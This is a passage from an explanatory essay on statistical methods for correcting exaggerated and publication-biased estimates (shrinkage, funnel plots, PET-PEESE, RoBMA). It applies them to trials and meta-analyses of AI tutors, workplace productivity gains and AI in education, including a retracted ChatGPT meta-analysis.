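Besides the estimate and its standard error, shrinkage needs two numbers that describe the earlier evidence. One is *m*, the average effect to expect from interventions of this kind, and the other is τ, the amount by which true effects vary around that average. Together they make up the prior. If the prior and the noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate is:

shrunken estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (b − m)

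The fraction in square brackets is the weight on the new trial. It is close to 1 when the trial is precise or true effects vary widely, and close to 0 when the trial is noisy and earlier effects were similar to one another.

Ganong and colleagues apply the formula to a study of a British law that made large firms publish figures on gender equality. The study estimated that the law cut the gender pay gap by 18.8%, with a standard error of 8.1. Across this study and three others of similar laws, the average cut was 11.6% and true effects varied with a standard deviation of 7.6. The formula gives this study a little under half the weight, so the estimate shrinks to 14.9%.

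For Sierra Leone, suppose the prior is centred on 0.08 SD with a spread of 0.10. The centre is at the upper end of what Oreopoulos and Low found in their year-long comparisons in Tennessee, and the spread allows for tutors that do nothing and for some that add more than a quarter of a standard deviation. The weight on the trial's estimate is 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.118²), or 0.42. The estimate is 0.178 above the prior's centre, and 42% of that is 0.074, so the shrunken estimate is about 0.15 SD. By the same benchmark used for the "1.2 to 1.7 years", that is about 0.7 to 1.0 years of progress, which would still be a very good result for eight weeks of lessons.

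Other priors give different answers:

| Centre of prior (SD) | Spread (SD) | Weight on the trial | Shrunken estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 42% | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 15% | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 42% | 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.30 |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 74% | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 74% | 0.27 | 0.07 to 0.47 |

The spread of a reader's prior expectations matters as much as their centre. Someone who thinks AI tutors vary widely in quality should give the trial more weight than someone who thinks they all have much the same small effect. In the last row the estimate rises slightly, because that reader expected even more than the trial found. Readers who start from any of the first four rows would expect an effect below 0.258, but they should not conclude that it is zero.

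A more precise trial would leave less room for disagreement. If the same estimate had come with a standard error of 0.05, the prior centred on 0.08 with a spread of 0.10 would have pulled it down only to 0.22.

Shrinkage also has an advantage over the exaggeration ratio, because the reader doesn't need to know whether anyone filtered the results. Van Zwet and Cator show that selecting large estimates makes the raw estimates worse but not the shrunken ones, as long as the prior is right. Dividing an estimate by an exaggeration ratio and then shrinking the result would therefore discount it twice for the same problem.

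The shrunken figure is a better basis for planning the next trial. If the true effect is 0.15 SD, a repeat with another 48 classrooms would reach significance only about one time in four. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 230 classrooms. A smaller repeat is still useful if readers combine it with the first. For example, if a second trial of the same size found 0.10 SD, the two trials together would give an effect of 0.18 SD, with an interval of about 0.02 to 0.34. The second trial would not be significant on its own, and headline writers might describe it as a failure to replicate.

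### The record in other fields

A prior should describe the effects of all comparable interventions, including those whose trials went unpublished. Researchers in several fields have repeated studies, compared early results with later trials, or obtained complete sets of results to measure how much published results overstate these effects.

The most direct test comes from psychology. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), a large collaboration repeated 100 studies from three journals, using high-powered designs and the original materials where possible. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the repeats. The average effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.403 in the originals and 0.197 in the repeats. Because the repeats followed the original procedures closely, most of the decline probably reflects error in the first estimates,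 although differences between the participants may account for some of it.

*Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (JAMA, 2012) examined odds ratios of 5 or more in about 85,000 comparisons from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. In 9.7% of the comparisons, the first published trial showed a significant effect of that size. These trials had a median of only 18 events, such as recoveries or deaths. When the researchers included later trials, 90% of the effects became smaller, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. Only 46 of 500 sampled topics kept a very large and highly significant effect, and none of those concerned deaths. The pooled figures include the original trials, so the later trials alone must have shown even smaller effects.

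The same numbers are also a reason not to dismiss a large early effect. An odds ratio of 4.20 is still a big benefit, and it is 58% of the original effect on the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for ratios. In most of these cases, the first trial exaggerated a real effect.

Van Zwet and colleagues compiled the most general record, from Cochrane trials. A significant trial with the median power of 13% overstates its effect 2.9 times on average, the same ratio as for the Sierra Leone trial if the true effect is 0.10. Their better-known factor of 1.7 is for a trial that is just significant and has unknown power. It is lower because high-powered trials are more likely to reach significance, so a significant result suggests that power was better than average. Their method also produces a prior, centred on zero, that can be applied to any trial. For an estimate 2.19 standard errors from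 zero, as in Sierra Leone, the prior shrinks the estimate to about 66% of its original size, or 0.17 SD.

When US government teams adopted nudges from academic research, the average effect was much smaller than in the published trials. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a reworded letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares trials in academic journals with all 126 trials run by two of the largest government nudge teams in the United States, which covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 in the government trials.

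They attribute about 70% of this gap to selective publication made worse by low power, and most of the rest to governments using other kinds of nudge on other problems. By that estimate, correcting for selection alone would lower the journals' average from 8.7 to about 3.6 points, still above the governments' 1.4. Only part of the gap is therefore exaggeration, but anyone forecasting the effect of a government programme needs to allow for all of it.

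Ganong and colleagues estimated the steepest discounts, which left 12% to 21% of the simple averages for unemployment benefits, job programmes, nudges and cash transfers. Part of that gap arises because a simple average gives a small, noisy study as much weight as a large one, which has little to do with missing studies. In the cash-transfer studies, the simple average is a 13-cent rise in monthly consumption for each dollar. Giving less weight to the imprecise estimates cuts this to 3 cents before any correction for selection.

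| Record | Early or published effect | Later or corrected effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 repeated psychology studies | correlation of 0.403 | 0.197 | 49% |
| Very large effects in first medical trials | odds ratio of 11.88 | 4.20 | 58% (log scale) |
| Just-significant medical trials | 1.7 times the true effect | true effect | 59% |
| Nudges, journals against government | 8.7 points | 1.4 points | 16% |
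| Four areas of economics | simple average | corrected average | 12% to 21% |

Applying these shares directly to the Sierra Leone result would give 0.03 to 0.15 SD. The lower figures are misleading for a single trial because the economic discounts come from comparing the averages of whole literatures, and they would cut a precise estimate by as much as an imprecise one. A better way to use them is to lower the centre of the prior and then use the formula to calculate how much weight the new trial gets.

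### Whether these discounts carry over to AI

The best argument for applying results from other fields to AI trials is that the significance filter is arithmetic, so it exaggerates a noisy estimate of a chatbot's effect in the same way as a noisy estimate of a drug's effect. First or published estimates proved too large in psychology, medicine and economics, despite their different methods and subjects. AI trials are unlikely to be exempt, particularly since many are small and companies have a commercial interest in the results. Expert optimism is not a safe substitute for this record either. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the results of the government trials, most forecasters guessed too high, while people who worked on nudges were almost perfectly calibrated. The equivalent for AI tutors would be to ask people who have run educational software in ordinary schools, though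 they may have worked with much weaker tools.

Because AI models keep improving, the true effect may rise, and later trials could match or beat an early estimate that was too high at the time. This is a reason to expect more from the next version, but it doesn't make the first measurement any more precise. A reader should therefore shrink the old estimate first and then add a separate allowance for improvement.

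The choice of comparison group is a more serious difficulty. Van Zwet and colleagues accept that many statisticians will reject the idea that a new trial resembles tens of thousands of others in a database. They suggest that someone with good reasons for optimism can treat their method's answer as a lower bound on the chance of success, and that a pessimist can treat it as an upper bound. Their prior is centred on zero because it does not matter which treatment a trial calls A and which B. The direction does matter for an AI tutor, since an hour with a patient tutor seems more likely to help than to harm. That is a reason to centre the prior above zero, though not very far above, because the Turkish pupils who practised with ordinary ChatGPT did worse afterwards.

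A bell-curve prior can also lead us to underestimate a real breakthrough, because it treats extreme effects as almost impossible. Ganong and colleagues found that a bell curve fitted badly in three of their four areas, where a few effects were far larger than the rest. In the research on unemployment benefits, a more flexible method no longer pulled very large estimates back towards the average. If AI tools vary in the same way, with many that do little and a few that transform a task, the standard formula will shrink the estimates for the best ones too much. This problem matters most for estimates many standard errors from zero. The Sierra Leone result is only 2.19 standard errors from zero, so it could easily be an ordinary effect with some luck.

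A discount for selective publication makes sense only where there was selection. The government nudge trials had a lower average partly because DellaVigna and Linos included all of them. The Sierra Leone trial is the first in a series of registered trials in several countries, and Google and Fab AI say they will publish brief reports as the series proceeds. If they report every trial, whatever the result, readers can average the whole series with little correction for missing studies. The registry should show which trials are missing if they publish only the successes.

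Researchers can also begin to base a prior on AI trials themselves. According to *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, the number of studies that can support causal claims about AI in education rose from 20 in its March review to 52 in November. These studies resemble the Sierra Leone trial more than trials of nudges or drugs do, but if researchers have left disappointing results unpublished, the average effect across the 52 will be too high as well. Researchers can look for signs of missing results with funnel-plot methods, which compare the results of small and large studies.

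## Testing for missing studies: AI and workplace productivity

A single trial can't show whether others went unpublished, but a collection of trials can offer evidence, because missing results leave gaps in the pattern of published ones. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) looked for such gaps in 1,161 estimates from 41 studies of AI at work. The average productivity gain was 7% or 17%, depending on how they corrected for missing results.

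### Funnel plots and Egger's test

A funnel plot shows each estimate as a point, with effect size on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis, so the most precise estimates are at the top. Precise estimates should lie close to the average and imprecise ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. If researchers tend not to publish small or negative results from noisy studies, the bottom left corner will be emptier than the bottom right, as it is in Coupé and Wu's plot.

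Egger's test checks for the same pattern with a regression. If *b* is a study's estimate and *s* is its standard error, then:

b = a + c × s + noise

The average effect is the same in precise and noisy studies when *c* is zero, and larger in noisier studies when *c* is positive. Treating a positive *c* as a sign of missing studies assumes that the true effects in noisy studies are no larger than those in precise ones.

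That assumption may be wrong. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a tutorial for medical researchers, warns that funnel plots and Egger's test detect only "small-study effects", a tendency for smaller studies to report larger effects. Unpublished results can cause this, but so can weaker methods in small studies, participants who have more to gain, and closer attention to delivering the treatment properly.

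### Correcting the average with PET and PEESE

The same regression also gives a corrected average. A study with a standard error of zero would measure the true effect exactly, so chance could not push its result over the threshold for significance. The value of *a* is the regression's prediction for such a study. Used in this way, the regression is called PET, short for precision-effect test. A variant called PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error) uses the square of the standard error:

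b = a + c × s² + noise

Both are included because the significance filter produces a different pattern when AI has no effect than when it has a real one. The table shows the average published estimate if journals accept only significant positive results.

| Standard error | True effect 0% | True effect 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.7% | 15.0% |
| 5 points | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| 10 points | 23.4% | 26.1% |
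| 20 points | 46.8% | 48.9% |

If the true effect is zero, the average published estimate is always 2.34 times the standard error, so the points lie on a straight line through zero and PET correctly estimates zero. If the true effect is 15%, the filter barely affects precise studies, so the published average stays almost flat at first and then climbs as standard errors grow. PET's straight line through the 5-point and 20-point rows would then give a corrected effect of 5.5%, while a PEESE curve through the same rows would give 14.2%. But PEESE would give about 9% when the true effect is zero.

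Stanley and Doucouliagos, in *Meta-Regression Approximations to Reduce Publication Selection Bias*, therefore proposed a rule that combines PET and PEESE. The analyst runs PET first. If its corrected average differs significantly from zero, the analyst reports the PEESE figure, and otherwise the PET figure. In the simulations in the published version, PEESE had the smallest bias in most cases.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that the rule can add substantial bias to a literature that had none. Ganong and colleagues do not use the PET figure as a corrected average, because the filter makes the relationship between estimates and standard errors curved, so a straight line can be far off. In their example, true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and journals publish only significant positive results. PET could then produce any estimate between 0 and 0.8,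 depending on how precise the studies were.

### Trim-and-fill, selection models and RoBMA

Trim-and-fill removes the most extreme estimates from the crowded side of the funnel plot until the rest look symmetrical, and finds the centre of those that remain. It then restores the removed estimates and adds a mirror image of each across that centre to stand in for the missing studies. The method assumes that a complete funnel would be symmetrical and that the missing studies are the ones with the lowest estimates. The second assumption doesn't hold when journals filter by significance, since they may publish a significant negative result and reject a small positive one.

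Selection models instead estimate how the chance of publication depends on a result's significance. Suppose a collection has 60 results just above the significance threshold and 30 just below it. Without selection, the two numbers should be similar, so the model estimates that results just below the threshold were half as likely to be published and, in effect, counts each of them twice. Ganong and colleagues explain how such a model can separate selection from true effects by comparing precise studies with noisy ones. If publication depends only on how many standard errors a result is from zero, selection distorts both groups' distributions by the same proportion at each point, so dividing one by the other cancels it out. Like PET and PEESE, this works only if true effects are unrelated to precision.

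An analyst who cannot decide between these models can average them. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) fits models with and without publication bias and gives more weight to those that predicted the data better. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of AI and mathematics learning, used RoBMA to combine six selection models with PET and PEESE. The data lowered the probability of publication bias from 50% to 27%, but the range for the corrected average was still 0.00 to 0.72 SD, because the models gave different estimates and the data did not show which was right. Averaging assumes that at least one of the models is roughly right. If all of them correct for missing studies when the pattern actually comes from easier tasks, the average will have the same error.

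### Why Coupé and Wu prefer 17%

Coupé and Wu searched two academic databases, followed up references and watched social media for new papers. They found 45 studies of people using generative AI for real work, of which 41 reported enough information to calculate a percentage change. Thirty-three of the 41 were randomized experiments, and the most common subject was programming. They included working papers as well as journal articles, so studies did not need to be accepted by a journal to be counted, which removes one cause of publication bias.

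| Way of averaging | Gain in productivity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Figures in 20 abstracts | about 33% | not given |
| Simple mean of all estimates | 26.2% | 7.3 points |
| Median estimate | 14.7% | not given |
| Random effects | 18.9% | 3.3 points |
| Model that allows for clustering | 16.7% | 2.9 points |
| The same model with PET | 7.4% | 2.8 points |
| The same model with PEESE | 16.7% | 2.8 points |
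| Fixed effect | 1.5% | 0.1 points |

The average falls from 33% to 17% before any correction for missing studies. Authors tend to put their most striking number in the abstract, so the effects in abstracts are larger than those in the results tables. A few very large estimates also pull the mean far above the median. The clustering model gives less weight to imprecise estimates and accounts for the dependence between estimates from the same study.

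The choice between 17% and 7% depends on the rule for combining PET and PEESE, which is to report the PEESE estimate when PET's corrected average is significantly different from zero. PET's corrected average is 7.4%, about 2.6 standard errors from zero, so the PEESE estimate applies. In the PEESE regression, estimates are weakly related to their squared standard errors (slope 0.61, standard error 0.70), and the corrected average is the same as the uncorrected one. Coupé and Wu conclude that publication bias is probably not a major factor and that the average gain is about 17%.

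The paper's own results give good reason to prefer 7%. It chose between ways of averaging using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of how well a model fits the data, on which lower is better. By the same criterion, PET (−71.2) does much better than PEESE (10.1) or the uncorrected model (33.4). PET's slope is also more than five standard errors from zero, which is hard to explain by chance. The rule for choosing between PET and PEESE is also fragile, because a slightly noisier PET estimate would have counted as insignificant and cut the preferred figure from 17% to 7%.

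But a better fit to the published estimates does not make PET's prediction for a perfectly precise study correct. The earlier table shows how a straight line can turn a real effect of 15% into 5.5%. PET's estimate has also been less stable. In an earlier version of *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, which used percentage changes from 32 studies, PET gave 10.5% and PEESE gave 16.7%, the same as in the later version. PEESE's stability is only weak evidence for PEESE, though, because it made no correction either time.

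The 95% intervals are roughly 2% to 13% for PET and 11% to 22% for PEESE, which overlap slightly. Nothing in the paper rules out either the PET estimate of 7% or the PEESE estimate of 17%, so a range of 7% to 17% is a fairer summary of the average than 17% alone. That range describes only the average, and about one estimate in six was zero or negative. Coupé and Wu's model also predicts a gain of 22.5% for measures of quantity, such as speed, but only 8.0% for measures of quality. This difference is not statistically significant, but it is as large as the gap between PET and PEESE.

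The fixed-effect figure of 1.5% should not be used, although its tiny standard error makes it look like the most reliable number in the table. A fixed-effect model assumes that every study measures the same true effect, whether its subjects were writing short stories or running a start-up. It weights each estimate by 1/s², where s is the standard error, so an estimate with a standard error of 0.1 points counts 10,000 times as much as one with a standard error of 10 points. According to the earlier version of the paper, a handful of studies can therefore dominate the result. Coupé and Wu attribute 99.9% of the variation between estimates to real differences rather than chance, which contradicts the assumption of a single true effect.

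Ganong and colleagues found the same problem in research on job programmes. Three estimates with unusually small standard errors received most of the weight, even though they came from programmes quite unlike the one of interest. A precise estimate of a small effect in one setting is good evidence about that setting, but it should not outweigh forty studies of other kinds of work.

### Other reasons why small studies find larger effects

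Small studies may have larger true effects, which is the main objection to treating a lopsided funnel as evidence of missing studies. Their participants tend to do short tasks that suit the tool, under close supervision, whereas a trial with thousands of employees covers ordinary work and includes many people who ignore the tool. These differences could make the funnel lopsided even if researchers published every study.

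There is good evidence that the time AI saves depends on whether workers use it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, reports a six-month trial with 6,000 workers, half of whom received an AI tool in their email and office software. Those who used it spent three fewer hours a week on email, but the average saving across everyone with access was 1.4 hours. Alex Imas's newsletter article *Who Uses AI (and How)?* argues more generally that experiments with a set task measure the effect of AI on people who use it, but not who would choose to use it.

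Good planning can have the same result. Researchers who correctly expect a large effect need fewer participants to detect it, so they run a smaller trial. Ganong and colleagues list this among the ways true effects and standard errors can become related without selective publication.

The way Coupé and Wu calculate percentage gains can also make the funnel plot asymmetric. They divide both the estimate and its standard error by output without AI. If AI adds five tasks a month, with a standard error of two, the gain is 10% with a standard error of 4 points for workers who normally complete 50 tasks. For workers who normally complete 10, it is 50% with a standard error of 20 points. Across such results, larger estimates would have larger standard errors, even though AI added the same number of tasks.

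Scaling up for low use works the same way. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied GitHub's Copilot at several companies. In the early months at Microsoft and the consulting firm Accenture, developers who were assigned Copilot submitted 4.7% more sets of code changes, with a standard error of 3.6 points. Scaling the result to the developers who took up the tool raised the estimate to 20.2% and the standard error to 14.4 points. A meta-analysis that mixes the two kinds of estimate will tend to find larger effects in noisier results.

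Coupé and Wu also repeated their analysis with a measure based on the correlation between AI use and productivity. This allows a partial test of the objection, because the measure does not require dividing by a baseline. Across 1,934 estimates, effect size was not significantly linked to standard error in the models that allowed for clustering, and PET reduced the average only from 0.109 to 0.093. The link was strong in models that ignored clustering, but those models fitted the data much worse. The percentage scale may therefore have caused a good part of the funnel's lopsidedness, and this possibility favours the higher figure.

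They also added four characteristics to the PEESE regression: whether a study was an experiment, whether it concerned software, whether the tool was ChatGPT, and whether the outcome was a quantity. None had a significant effect on the percentage gain. This does not refute the objection, because none of the four measures how easy the task was or how closely the researchers supervised it. To test it, someone would have to code each study for those features and check whether noisy studies still found larger effects among similar tasks.

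If easier tasks and closer supervision explain the pattern, a large employer's results may resemble those of the big trials. A figure nearer 7% could then be the better forecast for that employer, even if no researcher withheld a result.

### Evidence from registries and unpublished company trials

The most direct way to tell whether missing studies or real differences between trials explain the large effects is to find the missing studies. Suppose an investigator obtained the results of every trial of an AI tool, published or not. If the unpublished trials had similar tasks and sizes to the published ones but smaller effects, selective publication would be the likely cause. If small trials still found larger effects in the complete set, differences between the trials themselves would have to explain it. DellaVigna and Linos could separate these explanations for nudges because they had every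 trial run by two government teams.

A public registry could provide such a list for AI if researchers registered every trial before it started. An investigator could then count the entries without results and ask for the data. But companies run many workplace trials as ordinary business decisions and register them late or never. Peng (2024) registered the three company trials of Copilot, under the title *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, on 7 October 2024, although the entry gives May 2023 as the end of the intervention. Cui and colleagues explain that the companies ran the trials and the academics only analysed the data. An entry made after the results are known cannot show how many other trials a company ran but did not report.

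Cui and colleagues describe one such trial in an appendix. Accenture began an earlier Copilot experiment in Southeast Asia in April 2023 and abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees, including 42% of the developers taking part. Among the 204 who remained, those with Copilot completed an estimated 39% fewer tasks. The standard error was 37 points, so only a gain or loss of more than 72% would have been statistically significant. When imprecise negative results like this one are missing, the bottom left of a funnel plot is left empty.

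The headline estimate from the other three trials, which included 4,867 developers, was a 26.08% increase in completed tasks (standard error 10.3 points). Adding the abandoned trial in a simple precision-weighted average would lower the estimate to about 21% (standard error 9.9 points), which is a fifth smaller but still statistically significant.

Cui and colleagues had reasons to leave the trial out. Microsoft had stopped logging some of the data, so they could not tell when developers in the control group began using Copilot. The estimated effects on two other measures of output, the numbers of saved code changes and software builds, were positive but just as uncertain. Accenture also appears to have stopped because of the layoffs rather than disappointing results. But a reader of the headline would not have known that the trial existed, and other companies may have abandoned trials that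 no academic has described. One known case cannot show how common such trials are. Microsoft could help answer this by listing every company that has tested Copilot by random assignment, with the results or the reason for stopping.

Another test would be to look for a sudden drop in the number of results just below the significance threshold. Selective publication should produce such a drop, whereas easier tasks in small studies should not. But the test needs a lot of data. Ganong and colleagues estimated a drop at the threshold in all four economic literatures they examined, but could rule out chance in only one.

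### Pooled estimates in 2026

Coupé and Wu's entry in the economics index RePEc lists only the 2025 working paper. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since reported a much larger meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find and read studies and extract their results, and they plan to keep updating the analysis. As of 26 October, it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with generative AI performed 0.53 SD better on average than people working alone (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61).

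This figure does not replace the 17%, because it covers many tasks besides paid work and uses a different unit. Converting it to a percentage requires knowing how much performance varies between people. If the standard deviation of workers' output is 30% of the average, 0.53 SD is a gain of about 16%, and if it is 60%, about 32%. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled only studies of programming.

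Vaccaro and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed papers in English, which leaves out the working papers and company reports where disappointing results are most likely to appear. In Egger's test, smaller experiments had larger effects, a pattern so strong that chance would rarely produce it (p < 0.001). Trim-and-fill, however, added no studies and left the average at 0.53. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this does not settle whether studies are missing. Their version of Egger's test is the same regression as PET, so it must also have produced a corrected average, but the paper does not report one. That average would be useful but would need some caution, because the formula for the standard error of an effect measured in standard deviations includes the effect itself, so large estimates automatically have slightly larger standard errors.

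Surveys of workers find much smaller time savings than either meta-analysis might suggest. In its review *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), the International Labour Organization reports that workers say they save a few per cent of their hours. The two kinds of figure are compatible because Coupé and Wu's average applies only to tasks done with AI. If those tasks fill a fifth of the working week, a 17% gain in productivity on them frees about 3% of working hours.

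## Meta-analyses of AI and learning after correction

Most of the dozens of published meta-analyses of AI and learning report large benefits. In the largest reanalysis so far, correcting for missing studies removed about two thirds of the average effect, but other careful analysts have found almost nothing to correct. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the original studies and in the meta-analyses, which no correction for missing studies can remove.

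### The Wang and Fan meta-analysis

On 6 May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education in the Springer Nature journal *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*. They reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.867 SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 81st percentile. They also reported gains of 0.456 SD in pupils' perceptions of their learning and 0.457 SD in higher-order thinking.

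Within a month, readers had opened the paper almost 400,000 times, Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh told 404 Media (*'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, 2026). Other researchers later cited it more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

The first reanalysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* (Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers, 2025), took six days. It found that the effects shrank greatly after correction and that the evidence of a benefit disappeared. *LLAMA LIMA*, the regularly updated meta-analysis of AI and mathematics learning, gives the corrected estimate as 0.37 SD. The reanalysis reports "no evidence" of an effect despite this positive estimate because the corrected data could not distinguish a real benefit from none.

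Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway soon found more basic faults. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, they described many mistakes in copying data from the original studies and urged the editors to consider retraction. According to Plagiarism Today, they also pointed out that Wang and Fan's forest plot, a chart of each study's result and the overall average, implied an effect of about 0.5 SD. One of the 51 studies had itself been retracted.

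The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publication. The editor cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions, but did not list them. Wang and Fan did not reply to the journal's letters about the retraction.

The retracted figure of 0.867 deserves no weight, but most of the studies behind it remain in print and in other meta-analyses. The corrected figure of 0.37 is not a safe replacement, because Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data, including any copying errors.

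### The average across 67 meta-analyses

Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, then examined a much larger part of the literature, analysing 1,840 individual effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses instead of the 67 averages. The averages would have been a poor starting point because meta-analyses in this field often cover the same studies. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification*, list ten closely related meta-analyses, most of which cover research from 2022 to 2024. According to the researcher Ilkka Tuomi, quoted by 404 Media, Wang and Fan's search terms even repeated the spelling mistakes in an earlier meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues.

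Bartoš and colleagues found strong evidence of severe publication bias. Their corrected average effect was 0.196 SD, about a third of the uncorrected average, so the uncorrected average was about 0.6 SD. If their model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the average effect lies between 0.000 and 0.323 SD (the 95% credible interval).

An average gain of 0.196 SD would still be valuable. Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* that school closures during the pandemic set pupils back by about 0.12 SD, or roughly 30% of a school year. On the same scale, 0.196 SD is about half a school year.

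The prediction interval, however, runs from −1.521 to 1.908 SD, so the true effect in a new setting could be a large loss or a very large gain. If true effects follow a bell curve, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.87 across settings. AI would then reduce learning in about 41% of settings and raise it by more than 0.5 SD in about 36%.

This range matters more than the average to a school choosing a tool, because the school will get the effect of one tool on its own pupils. A ministry that funds many tools in thousands of classrooms can plan around the average, since the gains and losses partly cancel out. A school cannot easily pick a safer category of tool, because Bartoš and colleagues found no subgroup with consistent benefits. More studies of the same kind would narrow the credible interval around the average, but they would not make the tools more alike. A trial of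 the particular tool in similar schools would be much more useful to the school.

The published range probably exaggerates how much the tools differ. A loss of 1.5 SD would take a pupil from the middle of the class to the bottom 7%, which is hard to imagine from an ordinary teaching aid. Some of the spread must come from groups that differed before the study, and some from mistakes. For example, a reviewer who confuses the standard error with the standard deviation in a class of 25 will calculate an effect five times too large. The 41% shows how little a school can learn about its own case from the published studies as a whole, but these problems mean it is not a credible forecast of the share of schools AI would harm.

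A low average also does not justify heavily discounting every positive trial. In the shrinkage formula, a prior centred on 0.196 SD with a spread of 0.20 would lower the Sierra Leone estimate only from 0.258 to 0.24. With a spread of 0.87, the estimate would barely change. The earlier calculation used a prior centred on 0.08, which is lower than the corrected average of this literature.

Bartoš and colleagues found no substantial difference between studies published before and after 2023. This is surprising because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could do far more than earlier educational software. Perhaps how teachers use a tool matters more than the technology, or perhaps early chatbots were a real improvement but the studies of them were too hurried to detect it. Either way, the comparison is of little use for judging current models. In *LLAMA LIMA*, for instance, 28 of the 37 studies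 tested technology from 2024 or earlier.

### O'Neill's audit

In *Presumed Effective* (2026), Patrick O'Neill audited 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses on AI in education and found serious problems in all of them. None adequately assessed publication bias and all had severe heterogeneity, according to Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. He also found misapplied or miscalculated statistics.

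O'Neill's more fundamental objection is that "AI" covers different treatments. One pupil may use a chatbot to write an essay, while another uses it to get questions about a draft. Both count as using ChatGPT, but the average of the two effects describes neither, and correcting the statistics would not change that.

The audit shows that peer review and a high citation count are poor guides to whether a pooled estimate is sound. The true effect could still be large, because a faulty calculation can produce a number close to the truth. Determining its size requires redoing the analysis with better studies and methods.

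### Larger effects in mathematics and health education

*LLAMA LIMA* is the best attempt to do that for mathematics. A team at the University of Education Freiburg searches for new studies every two months and publishes each revised analysis. The sixth version, from November 2026, covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants and estimates the average effect of generative AI at 0.52 SD (95% credible interval 0.32 to 0.72). Correcting for publication bias lowers the estimate to 0.50.

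The team calls its evidence against publication bias "anecdotal", the weakest category on the scale it uses. Its corrected 95% interval, 0.00 to 0.72 SD, reaches zero because the method averages models in which AI has an effect with models in which the effect is exactly zero. Given the data, the zero models have a combined probability of about 4%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at the bottom, so the interval has to include zero. The same analysis gives a 96% probability that there is some effect. The interval in the 2026 study by Bartoš and colleagues probably starts at exactly 0.000 for the same reason.

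The Freiburg analysis handles suspicious studies well. When a paper has implausible data or cites references that do not exist, the team contacts its authors and excludes the study if they do not reply. The latest version dropped two studies, one because the team had misclassified its control group and the other because it used another group's data without acknowledgement. A living meta-analysis can remove such a study at its next update, whereas Wang and Fan's average stayed in the journal for nearly a year.

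Even this more favourable evidence leaves a school with considerable uncertainty. True effects vary between the mathematics studies with a standard deviation of about 0.42. This implies a prediction interval of roughly −0.3 to 1.4 SD for a new study. The chance of a negative effect would be about 11%, much lower than the 41% for the wider literature.

The Freiburg team found larger effects when a teacher taught both groups and AI was added for one (0.68 SD) than when AI replaced the teacher (0.09 SD). Only four studies tested replacement, and the interval for their estimate is wide (−0.35 to 0.52). The two kinds of study may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that replacing teachers fails, but it is a reason to test AI alongside teaching first. The 12 trials that randomized individuals found an average effect of 0.35 SD, compared with 0.54 SD in studies without randomization.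 The evidence that study design affects the results was inconclusive, but a cautious reader might start from the lower estimate.

*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (2026) produced a similar estimate for a different group of learners, future doctors, nurses and other health workers. It covers 66 randomized trials with 4,911 participants. In the 12 trials that measured how study aids based on language models affected theoretical knowledge, the average gain was 0.53 SD (95% interval 0.13 to 0.94). The review excluded non-randomized studies, so a lack of randomization cannot explain that gain.

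The review nevertheless rates the certainty of this result as very low and considers the evidence insufficient to guide teaching. Most of the trials had a high risk of bias. Many did not adequately conceal from staff which group the next student would join, so staff could have steered keener students towards the AI group. Students and teachers also usually knew who had AI. The study aids had larger effects on satisfaction (0.93 SD) and confidence (0.91 SD) than on knowledge, but those two figures do not measure learning.

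Many of the review's prediction intervals include zero. The interval for satisfaction with the study aids, based on seven trials, runs from −0.40 to 2.26 SD. The interval for confidence after practising with simulated patients runs from −14.49 to 17.20, but no teaching method could produce effects that large in either direction. It is so wide because it comes from only two trials with 100 participants in total, and it is not evidence that simulated patients harm confidence.

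### Why the corrected averages differ

| Evidence | Average before correction (SD) | Average after correction (SD) |
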